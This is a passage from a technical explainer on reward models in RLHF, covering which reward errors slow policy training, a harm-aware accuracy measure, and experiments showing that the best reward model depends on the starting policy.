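- **The reward is wrong but below the policy's starting average.** The second factor is negative, and it stays negative because V doesn't fall during idealized training. If a bad answer deserves −1 and gets −0.5 while the average is 0, training pushes it down either way. The exception is when the answer is actually the best one.
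- **The answer is very rare.** The first factor is close to zero, so the reward hardly matters at first.

The second type doesn't stay benign forever. In the earlier example of a reward model with a tiny average error, the flattering essay makes up only 0.1% of the answers at first, but the policy that maximizes the reward always writes it. Early training pushes about 100 times as hard on the correct answer as on the essay, so the policy moves towards the correct answer first. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently rare answers make little difference up to a chosen point in training, but the answers must be exponentially rarer the later that point is.

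Beneficial errors involve mediocre answers. Suppose that a policy has 81 possible answers to a prompt. One is excellent, with a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%. Another is mediocre, with a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%. The other 79 are bad, with a reward of −1 and a probability of 1% each. (The three rewards come from an experiment in the paper, and the probabilities are invented.)

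The average reward is −0.62, so the pushes are:

excellent answer: 0.01 × (1 + 0.62) = 0.016

mediocre answer: 0.20 × (0.8 + 0.62) = 0.284

Training reinforces the mediocre answer more than 17 times as fast as the excellent one. After ten updates with a step size of 1, the mediocre answer's probability is about 89%, and the excellent answer's has fallen to about 0.2%. The average reward is then approaching 0.8, so each further update changes the policy little. Even after 1,000 updates, the excellent answer's probability is below 0.001%.

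Now suppose that the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the same score as the 79 bad ones. If we count ties as errors, the model's ranking accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. Yet only the excellent answer now scores above average, and its probability passes 90% after about 60 updates.

Shang and colleagues prove that this difference in training time can be made arbitrarily large by making the excellent answer rare enough. Through the same mechanism, a reward model that gives a common bad answer a middling reward can delay training even if it still scores the best answer higher. This error is distinct from the familiar one of scoring a bad answer highest.

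Real policies don't have a separate logit for each answer, so training on one answer also changes the probability of similar ones. The full equation includes a term for this. If the mediocre and excellent answers are similar, training on the mediocre one may also make the excellent one more likely, and the policy won't necessarily get stuck. For example, a policy that learns to mention scattering without explaining it may be closer to explaining it well. If the answers are so dissimilar that training on the mediocre one makes the excellent one less likely, the policy may never reach the excellent one.

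Researchers showed the effect in an actual language model by adding two checkable requirements to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier for the starting policy, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. They also found cases where partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so this normalization evidently doesn't prevent a policy from getting stuck on mediocre answers.

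### Harm-aware accuracy

Ranking accuracy counts every reversed pair as equally bad. Shang and colleagues propose a version that forgives reversals that are unlikely to do harm. A pair counts as correct if:

r(x, rejected) < the larger of r(x, chosen) and the policy's average reward on x

Suppose the policy's answers to a prompt score 1.0 on average, and a reward model gives the chosen answer 0.3 and the rejected one 0.6. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training would make both answers less likely. If the scores were 1.3 and 1.6, it would be an error under both. When there are several rejected answers, it is an error under harm-aware accuracy only if the highest-scoring one scores above both the chosen answer and the policy's average.

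Calculating the average requires samples from the policy but no new labels. Rescaling the rewards or shifting them by a constant for each prompt doesn't change the result. The measure is more lenient than ordinary accuracy, so the two percentages aren't comparable. A reward model that scored answers at random, with an average equal to the median, would get 62.5% of pairs right instead of 50%.

This leniency can hide errors that matter for training. If an excellent chosen answer scores below the policy's average, training on the reward model pushes the policy away from that answer, but the measure still counts the pair as correct as long as the rejected answer is also below average. A reward model that scored the policy's own answers above everything in the test set would get 100% on this measure.

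To test the measure, the researchers trained four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters, each with 13 reward models and three runs per combination. ArmoRM was again the gold reward model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain than choosing the one with the highest ordinary accuracy. The advantage also appeared with another set of prompts, another gold reward model and a GPT model as the judge. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

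The correlations remained weak, however. None of the accuracy measures had a Spearman correlation above 0.4 in the main experiment, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, the approximate 95% interval for a correlation of 0.4 is −0.19 to 0.78, so the results for a single policy are consistent with a true correlation of zero. The main evidence for harm-aware accuracy is that the improvement appeared in several settings. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results much less well than accuracy on the training prompts. Shang and colleagues suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the true reward for any measure based on them to work well.

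### Does a metric have to take the policy into account?

Razin and colleagues prove that there are pairs of reward models for which the better choice depends on the starting policy. For example, a prompt may have two excellent answers, where one reward model gives a high score only to the first and another gives a high score only to the second. A policy that often writes the first answer and almost never the second learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes the second answer and almost never the first. A metric calculated from the reward models alone must rank them in the same order for both policies, so its ranking will be wrong for one of the policies.

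The researchers also trained six policies with four public reward models. The entries are the rises in gold score:

| Starting policy | GRM-Gemma (2B) | GRM-Llama (3B) | RM-Tulu (8B) | RM-Gemma (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | **0.176** | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.140 | **0.167** | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.280 | 0.278 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.248 | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.243 |
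| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | **0.124** | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.096 | **0.099** | 0.091 | 0.094 |

RM-Tulu was the best reward model for Llama-3.2-1B, where its reward variance was 0.600, and the worst for the Instruct version of the same model, where its variance was 0.299. The mismatch between reward models and policies in the RewardBench 2 experiments also suggests that how well a reward model works depends on the policy.

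Developers can still evaluate a reward model intrinsically, without training a policy. Sampling ten answers to each of 500 prompts, as Razin and colleagues did, is enough to estimate reward variance, and developers can reuse the answers for every reward model they test. Measuring accuracy on the same answers would also require labels.

The table also lets us check how well different scores would have worked for choosing a reward model. For each policy, we pick the reward model with the highest score and calculate how much of the best available gain is lost:

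| Rule for choosing | Depends on the policy? | Average share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Highest RewardBench score | No | 5% |
| Highest accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | No | 10% |
| Highest accuracy on the policy's own answers | Yes | 4% to 6%, depending on how we break one tie |
| Average of variance and accuracy | Yes | 6% |
| Highest reward variance | Yes | 22% |
| Random choice | No | 12% |

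Selecting the reward model with the highest score variance did worse than selecting one at random. That was always RM-Gemma, which was inaccurate and produced the worst policy in four of the six cases. Selecting by RewardBench score, which ignores the policy, did about as well as the best policy-aware rules. Four reward models are too few to show that this would happen again, and newer reward models that all score highly would be harder to tell apart. But the theorem shows only that selecting by a general score must sometimes lead to the wrong choice, and in this small comparison the wrong choices did not make the policies much worse.

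A general score also helps developers find defects. If a reward model scores buggy code above correct code, or gives lower scores to answers that mention a particular group of people, developers will want to fix it before they choose a policy. The defect may harm the next policy they train even if the first one's answers rarely trigger it.
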